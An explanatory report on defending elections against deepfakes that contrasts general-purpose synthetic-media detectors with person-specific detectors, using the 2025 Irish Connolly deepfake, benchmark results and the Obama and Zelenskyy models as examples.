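# Defending Elections and Officials from Deepfakes: Protecting Named People or Detecting All Synthetic Media

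## Fakes of public figures and three ways to check them

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that a generative model has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Politicians, officials and newsreaders are convenient subjects because hours of recordings of their faces and voices are already online. Engineers have built two kinds of detector for such fakes. A general-purpose detector scores whether a file is synthetic without knowing who is in it. A person-specific detector compares the file with genuine recordings of one named person. A third approach attaches a signed record of origin to media when someone makes or edits it, so it does not rely on detection.

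### The Connolly video

On the Tuesday evening before Ireland's presidential election of Friday 24 October 2025, a video began to circulate that looked like a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) gives much of the script. A synthetic version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate who led the polls, had withdrawn. A synthetic Connolly then said "with great regret" that her campaign was over, and a voice from a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine." Finally, a synthetic Paul Cunningham, RTÉ's political correspondent, said that the election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

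The video came from an account named "RTÉ News AI", which had a Facebook page and a YouTube channel. The number of people who saw it is unclear. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook over almost 12 hours, while The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 Facebook views. Neither outlet explains its count. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* also reports tens of thousands of views on X.

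Researchers who study fakes thought the video unusually good. In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, Aidan O'Brien, a researcher at the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), noted that the studio set and graphics were correct and that the synthetic voices pronounced Irish names properly. He guessed that the maker knew Irish politics well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks disinformation and extremism, judged in *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) that the video lacked many of the usual giveaways, such as garbled text or sound out of step with the picture. But a few days earlier, ISD's Ciarán O'Connor had mentioned "some glitches and out-of-sync audio" in RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. The video probably had flaws that a patient viewer could find, but few people scrolling through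 Facebook at night watch that carefully.

Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. They flagged it to the platforms through channels agreed in advance. If the Irish Times has the timing right, most of the 12 hours passed after that. Meta then removed the account from Facebook, YouTube terminated the channel, and X left the posts up with a "manipulated media" label. The Commission could only ask the platforms to act, because its legal powers over online disinformation had not come into force and it relied on a voluntary arrangement with them, as election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe noted in ODIHR's *Ireland Presidential Election 24 October 2025* (2026).

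Connolly called the video a fabrication, filed a complaint with the Commission and asked people to report it and not share it. She still won, with 63% of first-preference votes (International IDEA, *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*), but a landslide is weak evidence of how the same video would affect a close race. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, expects that a similar fake in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The UK commission has since piloted its own monitoring system.

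Other political deepfakes have an obvious source. In the same week, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York City posted an AI-generated attack ad on his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. It showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands and portrayed his supporters as criminals. A Cuomo spokesperson told reporters that the video was an unfinished proposal that nobody had approved, and that it was up for five minutes. In that time, users saved it and went on to share it widely. Nobody needed forensic software to learn who had published the video, and critics objected to what it depicted, which they called racist.

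### Kinds of fake

The techniques differ in how much of a real person's recorded image or voice remains in the file, and this determines which defences can work.

| Kind of fake | What the maker changes | Is there a recognisable person? |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Puts the target's face on someone else's body and performance | Yes, by face; the movements belong to the performer |
| Reenactment | Drives the target's face or body with another person's movements | Yes, by appearance; the movements are imported |
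| Lip-sync | Alters only the mouth in footage of the target, to fit new audio | Yes; most of the picture is genuine |
| Cloned voice | Generates speech that sounds like the target | Yes, by ear only |
| Wholly generated scene | Creates the entire picture, often with sound | Sometimes |

Cloned voices have already turned up in elections with no picture attached. Voters in New Hampshire answered their phones in January 2024 to a synthetic Joe Biden telling Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake recordings circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. (Impersonators also use cloned voices to pose as officials in calls and messages to particular people.)

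Wholly generated scenes are the most varied. During the Irish campaign somebody posted AI-generated images of a politician in handcuffs, but a generated image of a burning flag or a protest seen from overhead may show no recognisable person. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mentions such flag and protest images among the political fakes that circulate on social media, and observes that many detection tools focus on human faces.

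A single video can combine several of these. The Connolly video had three synthetic speakers and an invented crowd, and O'Brien found genuine footage cut in among the AI-generated material. He called that part a "shallow fake", a term for misleading media made by ordinary editing.

### Three questions to ask of a file

**Is it synthetic?** A general-purpose detector checks for this, and the Connolly video was synthetic. Some viewers already had that information, because the account had "AI" in its name and YouTube's copy carried a label for synthetic content, although Facebook's did not. Some commenters believed the video anyway. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on the Irish government's AI advisory council, searched RTÉ's website and other news sites for the story before he noticed the name of the Facebook page. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and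 Culloty, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads a video from YouTube gets a copy without the label.

A bigger difficulty is that synthetic media is not always deceptive. ISD collected 43 AI-made posts about the election, only 14% of which had a label. One showed Connolly and Humphreys riding donkeys while a jockey in "spoil the vote" colours overtook them. A good detector should score that post as highly as the false withdrawal, so a person still has to decide which of the two threatens an election. The genuine footage raises the opposite problem, because it helped to make the whole bulletin believable, yet a detector that sampled only those seconds would correctly find nothing synthetic. Lin and colleagues warn that simple cropping and splicing can mislead as effectively as a deepfake, and that detection efforts often overlook these edits.

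**Is this really the named person?** A person-specific detector checks whether the face, voice or mannerisms in a new file match those in a reference set of verified recordings, in this case of Connolly. This check is more relevant to a candidate because a finding that the woman in the clip is not Connolly directly undercuts the resignation speech. The detector also does not need to recognise the software that made the clip.

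But such a finding would have covered only her part of the video. The synthetic Ní Bheoláin was the first to report the withdrawal, and the synthetic Cunningham claimed that the election was off. To catch those parts, the system would also have needed reference sets for both journalists. The same account had posted a fake of another RTÉ presenter, Claire Byrne, announcing that 56% of the ballots coming in were spoilt. Enrolling every candidate would not have helped detect that video. This kind of detector also has nothing to compare when a fake shows a burning flag.

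A match does not show that a clip is presented truthfully. If an editor presents a real clip of Connolly from an earlier event as tonight's news, the system should still report a match, because the person in it is Connolly. A mismatch, like a finding that a clip is synthetic, does not distinguish a hoax from a joke, since the fake Connolly on the donkey would also be a mismatch.

**Who signed for it?** A publisher can attach a signed record to a file that states who made it and how it was edited. Content Credentials are the best-known format. If RTÉ had signed all its bulletins and Facebook had displayed the signatures, the missing signature on the fake would have helped only viewers who knew to expect one, because plenty of genuine video has none. Lin and colleagues also see a risk that, where platforms mark some content as AI-made, users will trust whatever is unmarked. A valid signature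 ties a file to a signer, but the signer may still be dishonest. A campaign could sign an attack advertisement full of synthetic footage, and the record of who made it and how would be accurate.

In Ireland, people mostly dealt with the video by asking an informal version of this last question. Scannell checked whether RTÉ had published the story. Meta removed the account under its rule against impersonating people, brands or organisations, according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*, and YouTube told the broadcaster that the offence was channel impersonation. O'Brien and Culloty report that YouTube also cited its policy on making a real person appear to say something they did not. The account had been active on YouTube since early September, and O'Brien and Culloty saw no evidence during the campaign that platforms scanned for AI-generated content before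 someone reported it.

None of these checks establishes whether a statement is true. ISD traced another falsehood from the same campaign, a made-up quotation in which a High Court judge criticised the nomination process. It needed no cloned voice and drew more than 100,000 views on X, in the same range as the Connolly video. Connolly settled the question of her withdrawal by stating that she was "absolutely still a candidate".

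### Scores, thresholds and errors

Detectors of both kinds usually produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it. In this invented example, a general-purpose detector scores nine files from 0 (looks genuine) to 1 (looks synthetic).

| File | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Newsreader announcing a false result | Fake | 0.95 |
| B. Candidate "resigning" | Fake | 0.80 |
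| C. Speech, blurred by repeated reposting | Genuine | 0.70 |
| D. Interview with altered lips | Fake | 0.60 |
| E. Phone footage of a rally | Genuine | 0.40 |
| F. Cloned voice over a still photograph | Fake | 0.35 |
| G. Studio interview | Genuine | 0.20 |
| H. Debate clip | Genuine | 0.10 |
| I. Press conference | Genuine | 0.05 |

The threshold is the score above which the system flags a file as fake. At 0.50 it flags A, B, C and D. File C is a false alarm, a genuine file flagged as fake. It is the only one among the five genuine files, so the false alarm rate is 20%. File F is a miss, a fake that the system fails to flag. With four fakes in the set, the miss rate is 25%.

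Moving the threshold trades one error for the other without changing the detector. At 0.75, the system flags only A and B, which eliminates the false alarms but misses half the fakes. At 0.30, it catches all four fakes but wrongly flags C and E, a false alarm rate of 40%. The best setting depends on what happens to flagged files, since wrongly sending a file to a human reviewer does less damage than wrongly deleting a candidate's speech.

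Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Four fakes and five genuine files make 20 possible pairs. The fake has the higher score in 17 of them. In the other three, genuine file C scores higher than fakes D and F, and genuine file E scores higher than F. The AUC is therefore 17/20, or 85%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ordering 100%. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can have a high AUC and still make many errors at the threshold its operator picks.

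The same terms apply to a person-specific detector, but its score measures how poorly a file matches the reference set. A false alarm is a real recording of Connolly that the system classifies as someone else, perhaps because she had a cold or the line was bad.

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best AUC from any academic or government detector was 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. This means that, given one random fake and one random real item, even the best of these detectors would rate the real one as more likely to be fake about a quarter of the time. Paid commercial tools generally did better than free ones. Carefully tuning the threshold let fewer fakes through, but Lin and colleagues doubt that average users have the expertise to do it.

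## Detectors that judge any image, audio or video

A general-purpose detector is usually a neural network that takes in a picture or a stretch of sound and outputs a score like those described above. It can work only if the software that made the fake left a trace in the pixels or sound wave and that trace survived being shared on social media.

### From training files to a verdict

Engineers start with a large collection of files labelled real or fake. For each file, the network outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong that number is. The usual loss is −log(*p*) for a fake and −log(1 − *p*) for a genuine file, so a fake that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and a fake that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The training software repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the total loss. The engineers don't have to specify what a fake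 looks like, but the network will use anything that separates the real files from the fake ones, including incidental differences in how the engineers collected them.

Some of what a detector picks up is real evidence that an image is synthetic. Many image generators build a picture at low resolution and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. Viewers cannot see the pattern, but software can reveal it by separating the image into different frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to pixel-by-pixel texture. Lin and colleagues at Purdue University look for such patterns by running each image through a denoising filter and subtracting the result from the original. This removes most of the content, such as the politician and the podium, and leaves the noise. They then use a Fourier transform to measure how much of each frequency the noise contains, and average the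 results over many images.

Face swaps leave a different kind of trace, because the software pastes a generated face into a genuine frame. The sharpness, colour or graininess may not match along the join. In video, small details can also change between frames when they should not, such as the edge of a jaw or the shape of an earring. A detector can check for lip-sync fakes by comparing the mouth with the soundtrack. A speaker has to close their lips to make a "p", "b" or "m", and a fake sometimes leaves them open.

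Many detectors can't use those last two clues because they score a video one frame at a time. Lin and colleagues had to run the academic detectors in their benchmark this way, since these accept only still images. They took ten random frames from each video, located the faces, cropped them and shrank them to the size the detector requires. Each frame received the score of its highest-scoring face. If any frame scored above 0.5, the video's score was the average of only the frames above 0.5. Otherwise, it was the average of all ten.

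Suppose nine frames score 0.05 and one scores 0.62. A plain average would be 0.11 and the video would pass, but under this rule the video scores 0.62 and gets a flag. Lin and colleagues chose the rule to catch videos with only one manipulated frame. However, one wrongly scored frame is also enough to flag a genuine video. If a detector wrongly scored 5% of genuine frames above 0.5, and the errors were independent, it would flag 40% of genuine videos. The true figure would be lower because frames from the same video resemble each other. Sampling can also miss synthetic content. If only 5% of a video is synthetic, ten random frames will miss that part 60% of the time.

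### Why the traces fade

The traces a detector looks for depend on the software that left them, and that software changes. Early face generators were mostly GANs (generative adversarial networks), which tended to put the eyes in the same place in every picture. Most well-known image generators since then have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* described a browser plugin that did well on GAN faces but rated a picture from Midjourney, a diffusion-era tool, as probably a real person.

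Three of the detectors in the Purdue benchmark came out of Semantic Forensics, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of them, built by the company Kitware to spot GAN images, missed all but one of the fake images and every fake video. Lin and colleagues do not attribute this to the design, because the programme had ended, the detectors may not have been updated since, and they were built for a kind of fake that is no longer typical.

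Current video generators make detection harder. Detectors that do well on older test sets often fail on generators they weren't trained on, so *DF26* (2026) provides a benchmark of synthetic public speaking made with seven recent generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. When a system like Veo generates the whole scene, there is no pasted face and therefore no seam, so a detector trained on face swaps may have nothing to detect.

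Many detectors also learn the quirks of a particular dataset instead of general signs of manipulation, according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field. One example involves GenImage, a collection of millions of images from eight generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that later analysis found its results were confounded by differences in compression and resolution, so a network could score well by telling file types apart.

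Platforms shrink and re-encode uploads to save bandwidth. This compression mainly discards fine detail that people hardly notice but that contains many of the traces detectors rely on. In the Purdue collection, 46% of the images were at 720p and another 41% at 480p, both low resolutions by current standards. Compression alters genuine pictures as well. Lin and colleagues found that the genuine images in their collection had quite different frequency patterns from those in laboratory datasets, many of which are celebrity portraits or sharp, uncompressed faces. So both the fakes and the real photographs on platforms can differ from the images a detector was trained on in the laboratory.

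Lin and colleagues also degraded the files further, with extra compression, blur, rotation and changes of colour and brightness. For most detectors the AUC changed by less than a tenth, and they suspect this is because social media had already degraded the files. Their explanation fits a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub, in which simple reductions in quality defeated most of the open-source detectors, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*.

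Open-source detectors had roughly half the AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, that they had on earlier benchmarks. A detector with a near-perfect AUC on those benchmarks would therefore do about as well as guessing. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

### The Purdue benchmark of political fakes

Lin and colleagues tested how well detectors work on the fakes that voters actually encounter. Their files come from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. Student researchers find files for it by following the news and by monitoring five social media platforms every week through separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts. Ten professional labellers judged each file without searching the web. Experts on political deepfakes then checked the doubtful files, and any file that at least one labeller had called real,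 against fact-checking sites. The team tested all the commercial tools in September 2025, and vendors update such tools often.

The best commercial tools did far better on images than the academic detectors, whose AUC peaked at about 75%. Reality Defender had the highest accuracy, 93.5%, with an AUC of 95.8%. Its published rates are consistent with 11 misses among 199 fakes and 4 false alarms among 32 genuine images. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general chatbot model not designed for forensics, had an AUC of 96.6%. Four of the nine commercial tools scored below 65% accuracy, although several companies in this market advertise 98% or more.

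Almost every detector did worse on video. Hive Moderation had the highest AUC of the commercial detectors, 78.0%, only about four points above the best academic one. GPT-5 again scored highest overall, at 85.3%, even though it received only ten frames from each video and no audio.

These AUCs are more informative than the accuracy figures, because most of the collection is fake. Lin and colleagues therefore compared every system with a "dummy" that labels every file fake. The dummy is about 86% accurate on images and 81.5% on videos. No commercial video tool beat it on accuracy, and only four of the nine image tools did. GPT-5 was less accurate than the dummy on both, at 84.6% on images and 68.8% on videos. But the dummy has an AUC of 50%, since it gives every file the same score, and it would be useless to an election official because it flags every genuine speech as fake.

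The paper is inconsistent about how many fake and genuine files it tested, which matters for working out the errors behind its accuracy figures. Its methods section lists 214 fake and 18 genuine images, and 146 fake and 27 genuine videos. With those counts, a dummy detector that called everything fake would have scored 92% on images and 84% on videos. The results instead fit 200 fake and 32 genuine images, and 141 fake and 32 genuine videos. One free model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, called everything fake and scored 86.21% on images (200 of 232) and 81.50% on videos (141 of 173).

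Lin and colleagues also misinterpret their own error measure. Their "false acceptance rate" is the share of fakes accepted as real. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's rate was 0%, which is consistent with never letting a fake through. Yet they took Hive's 65.96% on video as a strong tendency to call real videos fake. The arithmetic shows the reverse, with Hive missing 93 of the 141 fakes and wrongly flagging only 3 of the 32 genuine videos.

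This table gives several systems' errors on video, calculated from the published percentages. PG-FDD has the best video AUC of the academic detectors. Its total is smaller because Lin and colleagues scored academic detectors only on files in which software could find a face.

| System | Fakes missed | Genuine videos flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 0 of 141 | 32 of 32 | 81.5% | 50.0% |
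| PG-FDD | 6 of 132 | 25 of 28 | 80.6% | 73.7% |
| AI or Not | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 75.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 141 | 2 of 32 | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Hive Moderation | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 44.5% | 78.0% |

Ranking these detectors by accuracy puts them in nearly the wrong order. PG-FDD scored 80.6% but flagged almost every genuine video. The ten-frame rule probably contributed, because one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video. Hive scored only 44.5%, but a newsroom might prefer it because it rarely flagged a genuine video. Hive returned only a probability for each video, and the researchers chose the 0.5 cut-off that produced so many misses.

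The same thing happened with images. F3Net had the highest accuracy of any academic detector, 89.4%, and Lin and colleagues report that it was the only one to beat the dummy on images and videos combined. But the percentages imply that the images with detectable faces included 173 fakes and only 15 genuine images, and F3Net flagged all 15 genuine ones as fake. A dummy that labeled every one of those images fake would have scored 92%.

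In principle, an operator could get better results by picking a different threshold. Winston, a commercial image tool, had an accuracy of 62% but an AUC of 86%, so it was much better at ranking files by how likely they were to be fake than at classifying them. But setting a threshold requires files already known to be real or fake, and people use a detector because they lack such files. The best threshold would also change as new generators appeared.

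These numbers warrant some caution. With only 32 genuine videos, Hive's 3 false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%. The files are mostly American and feature a small number of politicians. The labels also count memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits as fake, so a tool could be marked wrong for correctly finding no AI in an ordinary edit. The team removed genuine footage with fake audio because most of the detectors have no access to sound. The test therefore leaves out a plausible kind of political fake that is cheap to make, a real speech with a cloned voice laid over it.

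### Detectors for cloned voices

Audio detectors work on the same principle as image detectors and fail in similar ways. Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof, a standard academic test, had equal error rates above 50%, worse than random guessing, on recordings from other sources.

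Newer detectors still show this pattern. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares several systems across different test sets. One of them, MoLEx, had an error of 0.03% on a set called In-the-Wild and 0.18% on another called FakeOrReal, but 31.94% on a set from a 2022 detection challenge. A buyer who saw only the first two results could not have predicted the third.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) is the most useful recent comparison because it tested people and a detector on the same task. Its 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments about genuine recordings and fakes from 138 speech generators. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, barely down from 95.5% in a similar study in 2021. But its accuracy dropped to about 84% on diffusion models and on models that produce speech piece by piece, as a chatbot produces text. The piece-by-piece models dominate the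 open-source tools that anyone can download, so the overall average makes the detector look a little better than it is.

People did much worse. They recognised fakes about as often as in 2021 (71% against 73%), but their accuracy on genuine recordings unexpectedly fell from 73% to 64%. They had become more suspicious of recordings in general. A detector could help most here by confirming that a real recording is real, but most published work is about catching fakes.

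Buyers have little independent evidence on commercial audio deepfake detectors. Podonos, a company that runs a leaderboard for them, keeps the correct answers private so that vendors cannot train on the test. The leaderboard had eight systems in May 2026 and has since grown to 28, of which 18 are commercial. These figures come from *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's announcement of its own ranking. A hidden test is better than a vendor's own test, but companies that rank low do not usually publish their results.

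*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a 2026 academic contest in which some teams built detectors and others cloned sixteen speakers' voices to evade them. The cloners' score was the quality of the audio multiplied by its success in evading detection, and nobody disclosed the generators in advance. This contest is closer to election conditions than a fixed test set is, because a hoaxer can run a clip through a public detector and keep changing it until it passes.

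### Asking a chatbot

A voter who wonders whether a picture is real is more likely to ask a chatbot than to pay for Reality Defender. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well chatbots answer such questions. Its researchers first used AI tools to make false election material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) lists some examples: someone pushing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration event. The researchers then gave the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic.

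Most of the chatbots misjudged whether images were synthetic, even images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that they were "terrible" at it. Some falsely linked a synthetic picture to an event or credited it to a real photographer, which would have left a voter who asked more convinced that the picture was real.

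This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's AUC of 96.6% on the Purdue images. Part of the difference is that Lin and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and measured whether fakes ranked above genuine images, while the Brennan Center asked for a verdict. But even with a fixed cut-off, GPT-5 missed only 18% of the Purdue images. A more likely explanation is that the Purdue images had circulated for months or years, and journalists had debunked some of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots did well partly because they can look things up online. The Brennan Center's images had never been published, so there were no debunkings to find. If that explains the difference, the Purdue score is a poor guide to how a chatbot would handle a new fake on the eve of a vote.

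Looking things up does not always help either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its articles on the subject.

On 2 August 2026, partway through the Brennan Center's work, California began requiring large AI companies to offer the public a free detection tool and to put machine-readable labels in the media they generate, which an analysis for the California Assembly calls "latent disclosures". A chatbot that reads such a label does not need to find traces of AI generation in the media itself. When the researchers tried again, Norden said, only Google's Gemini looked at the metadata, and its answers improved. It also made more modest claims, reporting what the metadata contained and advising the user to check other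 sources. Most chatbots still failed in a further round in October, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explains that most of them do not look for the labels.

Gemini succeeded on only five images, all made with Google's own generator. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks, and Gemini still identified all five. It did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora. Norden points out that one company's tool cannot necessarily read another company's marks.

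Companies' dedicated detectors are not much better. Compliance Week reports on a check of 13 AI companies by The Indicator, a publication, and the digital rights group WITNESS. Seven had no public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made, which should be the easiest test.

### Fakes with no known person in them

Despite these results, the best reason to rely on general detection is that it covers more kinds of fakes. None of the Brennan Center's three examples depends on a famous face, so reference sets of candidates would not help with the drop box or the forged memo. Lin and colleagues give a similar example of a stolen ballot box. Fakes like these target how the election is run instead of a politician, and they can endanger election workers, of whom few recordings exist.

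A general detector also works from the first day, so a candidate who entered the race last week gets the same check as a president, without supplying recordings or agreeing to have anyone store a model of her face. A single scan of the Connolly video could have covered the candidate, both journalists and the invented crowd.

In practice, many detectors cover less than this. The academic detectors in the Purdue benchmark were trained mainly on faces, and the percentages imply that 44 of the 232 images were left out of their results because the software found no face to crop. A general detector matters most for those images. Incode, a commercial tool built for identity checks, also rejects pictures without a large enough face. Reality Defender, Hive and the chatbots accept whole scenes, so an official worried about ballot boxes should start with tools like these and test them on pictures of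 ballot boxes. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would not catch every version of the memo, because a forger could type it in a word processor.

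## Detectors built around one known person

A general-purpose detector has to keep up with each new generator. Person-specific detectors partly avoid this problem because they model the politician, who changes more slowly than the generators do. The earliest ones needed a separate model for each person and hours of footage to train it. Most newer ones use a single network, trained on thousands of other people, that needs a few minutes of footage to cover a new politician.

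### One model per politician

In 2019, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues built models of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren for *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*. They reasoned that people move their faces in habitual combinations when they talk. Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A face swap or reenactment replaces these habits with those of a performer, and a lip-sync fake changes the mouth's movements so that they no longer match the rest of the face.

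The team downloaded between 4.4 hours (Warren) and 18.9 hours (Obama) of video per politician. They kept only stretches of at least ten seconds in which the politician was talking, no other face was visible and the camera barely moved. This left 2.2 hours of Warren and 12.5 hours of Obama, which they cut into overlapping ten-second clips.

Face-tracking software then took 20 measurements in every frame. Sixteen were small muscle movements, such as raising the inner eyebrow or pulling up the corners of the lips. The others were two directions of head rotation and the width and opening of the mouth. (The team dropped blinking because it did not help to tell people apart.) At 30 frames per second, each measurement becomes a series of 300 numbers per clip. The model keeps only how each pair of series moves together, using the Pearson correlation:

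r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

An *r* of 1 means the two measurements rise and fall together, −1 means one rises as the other falls, and 0 means no linear relationship. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip is described by 190 correlations.

The last step is a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary around the genuine clips and flags whatever falls outside. A classifier trained to separate Obama from other people would have accepted nearly all lip-sync fakes of him, because they resemble him much more than they resemble strangers.

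Agarwal's doctoral thesis, *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (2021), gives the results in detail. The team made face swaps of all five politicians by putting their faces on comedians who impersonated them. For Obama, they also had about an hour of lip-sync fakes and 12 minutes of reenactments. On ten-second clips of Obama, the AUC was 95% for face swaps, 97% for reenactments and 83% for lip-sync fakes. Taking the median score over a whole stretch of video raised the AUCs to 99%, 100% and 93%.

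At a threshold strict enough to let only 1% of the lip-sync clips pass as genuine, the model still rejected 70% of Obama's genuine clips. With whole stretches of video, it rejected 30%. Using only the 29 most helpful correlations raised the AUC on lip-sync clips to 95%, but the team used a sample of the fakes to choose them, so this version no longer relied on genuine footage alone.

Recompressing the videos hardly changed the results, which is an advantage over detectors that depend on faint traces in the pixels. Clip length mattered more, with an average AUC of 80% for two-second clips, 96% for ten-second clips and 98% for twenty-second clips.

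The setting in which Obama spoke mattered most. Agarwal had trained the model on Obama's weekly addresses, in which he spoke straight to the camera. The AUC fell to 61%, not much better than guessing, on interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, paused more and often glanced down. Adding interviews to the training footage raised it only to 82%. The model had partly learned how Obama delivers an address, and he moves differently when he is thinking about an answer.

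### The Zelenskyy model

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a deepfake appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to surrender. It was crude, and Zelenskyy had warned people to expect it, but it still appeared briefly on Ukrainian television. In response, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) presented a model that added 12 measurements of gesture to Agarwal's 20 facial measurements by tracking the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. That November, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) described a later version that included eight measurements of his voice, bringing the total to 40 measurements, which make 780 pairs.

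They trained the model on 506 minutes of footage of Zelenskyy in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. Some of the patterns the model learned are visible once someone points them out. Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm while his right hangs at his side, so his right elbow and shoulder move together as he sways. His smile is slightly lopsided.

Using face, gesture and voice measurements together, the model rejected every fake and every other person in the test, even at a threshold that accepted 99.9% of the genuine clips. At a threshold that accepted only 95% of genuine clips, the face alone caught 19% of the lip-sync fakes, gestures alone 15% and voice alone 70%. Face and gestures together caught 96%, because combining them adds 240 correlations between a facial movement and an arm movement.

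But the perfect score rests on very little deepfake footage. The test included two minutes of lip-sync fakes that a company had made for the study and one minute of the surrender video. The remaining two hours were decoys, recordings of other people, including Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Being able to tell Zelenskyy from Merkel doesn't mean the detector can spot someone who is trying to imitate him, a harder case that Agarwal covered with her impersonators.

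The figure for genuine clips also makes the model look more accurate than it is. The clips start about a sixth of a second apart, so neighbouring clips share about 98% of their footage. The researchers split them between training and testing at random, so nearly every genuine test clip had a near-copy in the training set. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model would reject a genuine new speech, which is what a president's press office would want to know.

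Boháček and Farid expected imitators to struggle because generators in 2022 produced only one frame or a few at a time and so could not reproduce patterns lasting ten seconds. This argument is weaker now that systems such as Veo 3.1 generate entire clips. Boháček and Farid kept the trained model private so that forgers could not practise against it, and offered it to reputable news organisations and government agencies.

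The main obstacle to wider use was the amount of footage required. In their experience a model needed at least eight hours, and they called the approach impractical for all but a few world leaders. Eight hours is probably not a strict minimum. Of Agarwal's five models, Warren's used the least footage and had the highest AUC on face swaps (98%), although her test contained only about two minutes of fakes.

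### One network for everyone

A shared encoder removes the need to train a model for each politician. An encoder is a network that turns a clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Engineers train it on many people until clips of the same person land close together and far from clips of anyone else. They can then enrol someone new by running a few genuine videos of that person through the network and storing the resulting points.

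In 2020, Agarwal and her colleagues trained a network to recognise behaviour in four-second clips of 5,994 people, who did not have to include the person being protected. They ran it alongside ordinary face recognition and classified a video as a face swap if the face matched one person and the movements matched another. This method could not detect lip-sync fakes, because the face and most of the movements in them come from the same person.

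*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) was designed to handle reenactments as well. It first fits a 3D morphable model to every frame. This statistical model, made from scans of many heads, describes any face as an average face plus weighted adjustments. Some of the weights, called coefficients, control the shape of the skull and features, while others control the expression or the position of the head. ID-Reveal uses 62 coefficients per frame and discards the pixels.

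Its designers wanted the encoder to rely on how a person moves and not just on how they look, so they trained it against a second network. This network combined one person's average face with another person's expressions, and was trained to make the encoder identify the result as the first person. It worked on one frame at a time, so it could imitate a face but not the timing of its movements. The encoder could therefore recognize the imitations more easily by using timing.

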